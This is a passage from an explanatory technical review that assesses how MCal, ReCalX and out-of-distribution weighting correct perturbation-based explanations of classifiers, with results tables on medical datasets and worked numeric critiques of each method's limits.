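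This problem is convex, so the search cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the best one. The first term on the right is a convex function of the scores and the second is linear. The scores depend linearly on W and b, and both this dependence and the averaging preserve convexity. The solution is not unique, because adding the same number to every entry of b leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so Sridhar and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they say that the search always reaches the same solution. The solution is also optimal only among linear corrections and only for this loss. The researchers could not minimise missingness bias directly, because it is calculated from counts of predicted classes and therefore changes in jumps.

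The bias depends on how much of the input is missing, so they recommend fitting a separate W and b for each share of hidden features. They used 16 shares for images and ten for text and tables. At each step of an explanation, MCal applies the correction fitted for the nearest share. For brain scans with four classes, a correction has 20 numbers and takes seconds to fit. With 1,000 classes, it would have about a million numbers, so they suggest adjusting each score separately, which needs 2,000 numbers.

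### Results on eight medical datasets

Sridhar and colleagues tested MCal on three sets of images with a vision transformer, two sets of medical exam questions with the language model Llama 3.1, and three tables of patient data with XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. The table shows the missingness bias, which is the drift in the shares of predicted classes. Lower is better. "Other fill" means the average colour for images, deleted tokens for text and the mean for tables. "Built-in" means masking hidden patches or tokens from attention, or using XGBoost's own handling of missing values.

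| Dataset | Unchanged | Other fill | Retrained | Built-in | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 0.118 | 0.151 | 0.0007 | 0.140 | 0.0074 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 0.170 | 0.097 | 0.0267 | 0.150 | 0.0088 |
| BreakHis (breast tissue) | 0.187 | 0.420 | 0.0219 | 0.154 | 0.0043 |
| MedQA (exam questions) | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.170 | 0.027 | 0.0009 |
| MedMCQA (exam questions) | 0.189 | 0.259 | 0.152 | 0.140 | 0.0090 |
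| PhysioNet (patient records) | 0.117 | 0.120 | 0.0056 | 0.081 | 0.0050 |
| Breast Cancer (tumour measurements) | 0.102 | 0.144 | 0.0057 | 0.213 | 0.00002 |
| CTG (fetal heart monitoring) | 0.106 | 0.070 | 0.0066 | 0.285 | 0.0034 |

MCal had the lowest bias on seven datasets, but retraining did better on the brain scans by a factor of eleven. MCal had an advantage in this comparison because it used a separate correction for every share, while the retrained classifier handled all shares with one set of weights. With a single correction for all shares, MCal usually did worse than retraining.

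The average colour lowered the bias for chest X-rays but raised it for brain scans and more than doubled it for breast tissue. The mean also looks harmful for two of the tables, but this is hard to interpret because the paper also describes the fill in the "unchanged" column as the mean and doesn't explain why the figures differ.

XGBoost's handling of missing values roughly doubled the bias for the breast cancer data and nearly tripled it for the heart monitoring data. At each branch of a tree, XGBoost sends a missing value in a default direction learned in training. This may explain the result if the training data had no missing values to learn that direction from. Masking patches from attention hardly helped with the medical images, whereas Jain and colleagues found a larger benefit on ImageNet.

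The evidence that MCal improves explanations is weaker. On the brain scans, Sridhar and colleagues kept only the features that LIME or SHAP ranked highest and found that the classifier's confidence fell less with MCal than without it. But they fitted MCal to restore the original prediction on filled inputs, so confidence should fall less even if the ranking is poor. Repeating the test with a random ranking would show how much of the improvement comes from the explanations.

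### Calibrating the confidence

Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, correct a different fault. They found that hiding features often ruins a classifier's calibration, which is the match between its confidence and its accuracy. If a classifier is calibrated, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. They developed ReCalX to restore calibration. ReCalX divides all the logits by a number T, the "temperature", before the softmax. It uses the true labels to fit a separate T for each range of the share of features hidden.

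ReCalX reduced the largest calibration error of a ResNet-50 with zero fills from 0.418 to 0.013. An ordinary temperature fitted on intact pictures reduced it only to 0.181, and increased the error for a vision transformer. ReCalX also made explanations more stable under tiny changes to the input. On a tabular electricity dataset, removing the three highest-ranked features and retraining raised the loss by 33% with ReCalX and 24% without it. However, that test shows which features a new network needs, and the original may have relied on others.

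Dividing all scores by the same positive number never changes which one is highest. With a temperature of 4, the probability of "healthy" for the filled brain scan with scores of 2 and 1 would drop from 73% to 56%, but the classifier would still label the scan "healthy". ReCalX therefore cannot reduce missingness bias as MCal's developers measure it. Their own results for temperature scaling are consistent with this, with values within 0.005 of the unchanged classifier's on seven of eight datasets. On the eighth, MedMCQA, the reported value is 0.781 instead of 0.189, which is probably an error.

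Decker and colleagues also prove a limit on how far poor calibration can distort a single explanation. With probability at least 1 − δ, the mean squared difference from the explanation of a perfectly calibrated classifier is at most

2 × (largest calibration error) + √(8 × ln(1/δ))

For 95% certainty, δ is 0.05 and the second term alone is 4.9. Contributions measured in probability lie between −1 and 1, so their squared difference cannot exceed 4. The theorem's bound is therefore uninformative at that level of certainty, even if the calibration error is zero.

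### Giving unfamiliar inputs less weight

We can also keep the classifier's outputs but give less weight to those for unfamiliar pictures. Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, trained a second network to estimate how familiar each filled picture is. Its score s is 1 if the picture resembles some class at least as closely as the original does, and 0 if it resembles no class more closely than a plain grey picture does. They multiply the classifier's probability for each filled picture by s.

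This is reasonable for RISE, where an unfamiliar picture simply adds less to the scores of its visible pixels. In sliding occlusion it backfires. The printed formula lacks a bracket, but the general rule gives

contribution = f_c(x) − s × f_c(x filled)

Suppose the probability is 0.9 and stays at 0.9 when we hide an empty region. The contribution should be zero, but it is 0.45 if s is 0.5. A stranger fill makes the region seem more important. Multiplying the whole difference between the two probabilities by s would avoid this.

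The familiarity score has a weakness too. It is high if a picture resembles any class, so a grid of black squares that looks like a crossword might count as familiar.

On ImageNet, the new version of RISE slightly improved the usual deletion score for ResNet-50, from 0.116 to 0.113, where lower is better. On VOC, a dataset with 20 classes, it worsened the score from 0.187 to 0.212. Qiu and colleagues report a clear improvement on VOC, from 0.120 to 0.083, only with their own version of the test, which multiplies the probabilities by the same familiarity score. The 39 participants in a study clearly preferred the new maps, but this doesn't show that the maps are more accurate.

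### Is it still the same classifier?

Hase and colleagues write that if filled inputs had been part of the training data, "we would be talking about a different model". They therefore criticise tests that explain one network and evaluate the explanation with another. They propose training a network from the start on inputs with parts hidden, and using that same network for the task. This answers the objection and only slightly reduces accuracy, but it doesn't help a hospital that wants to understand a classifier it already uses.

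A retrained copy is a poor substitute for such a classifier, as peaks A and B show. Checking that both networks make the same predictions isn't enough. The two income classifiers in Frye and colleagues' census example almost always agreed, but only one used the entry for sex.

The objection is much weaker against skipping tokens and layer masking, because both keep the original weights and give exactly the original output when nothing is hidden. They differ from the original classifier only on incomplete inputs, where every removal method has to add a rule, even if that rule is to fill the gap with grey. The best rule is the one that reveals most about how the classifier handles complete inputs.

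MCal and ReCalX are in between. They change only the classifier's final scores, and can leave the scores of intact inputs unchanged. But MCal is fitted to reproduce the original prediction even when the decisive evidence is hidden, so part of a corrected score reflects which classes are common in the fitting data.

### A correct average and a wrong map

Restoring the overall class frequencies doesn't ensure that individual explanations are right. Suppose the tumour score of a scan is 3, and two regions contain no evidence. Blacking out one lowers the score to 1, and blacking out the other leaves it at 3. The average drop is 1, so a correction might add 1 to every filled score. The contributions then change from 2 and 0 to 1 and −1. Their average is now zero, as it should be, but both are wrong, and the second region now counts as evidence against a tumour.

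In some cases MCal cannot change how the regions are ranked. For a classifier with a single output score, such as the one that distinguishes two types of bowel cancer, MCal multiplies the score by one number and adds another. Sliding occlusion hides the same share of the input at every position, so every position gets the same correction. If the multiplier is positive, the region that ranked first with a bad fill still ranks first. The ranking can change when the classifier has several classes, or with methods such as LIME that hide different shares of the input.

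Matching frequencies are not always desirable, either. If a classifier predicts "tumor" for 60% of clean scans and we hide every scan completely, the ideal output is a 60% probability of "tumor" for each one. The most probable class is then always "tumor", so the missingness bias is ln(1/0.6), or 0.51, which is higher than for any unchanged classifier in the table.

Calibration has the same limitation. Decker and colleagues point out that it is a property of a group of predictions and that nobody can check it for a single input.
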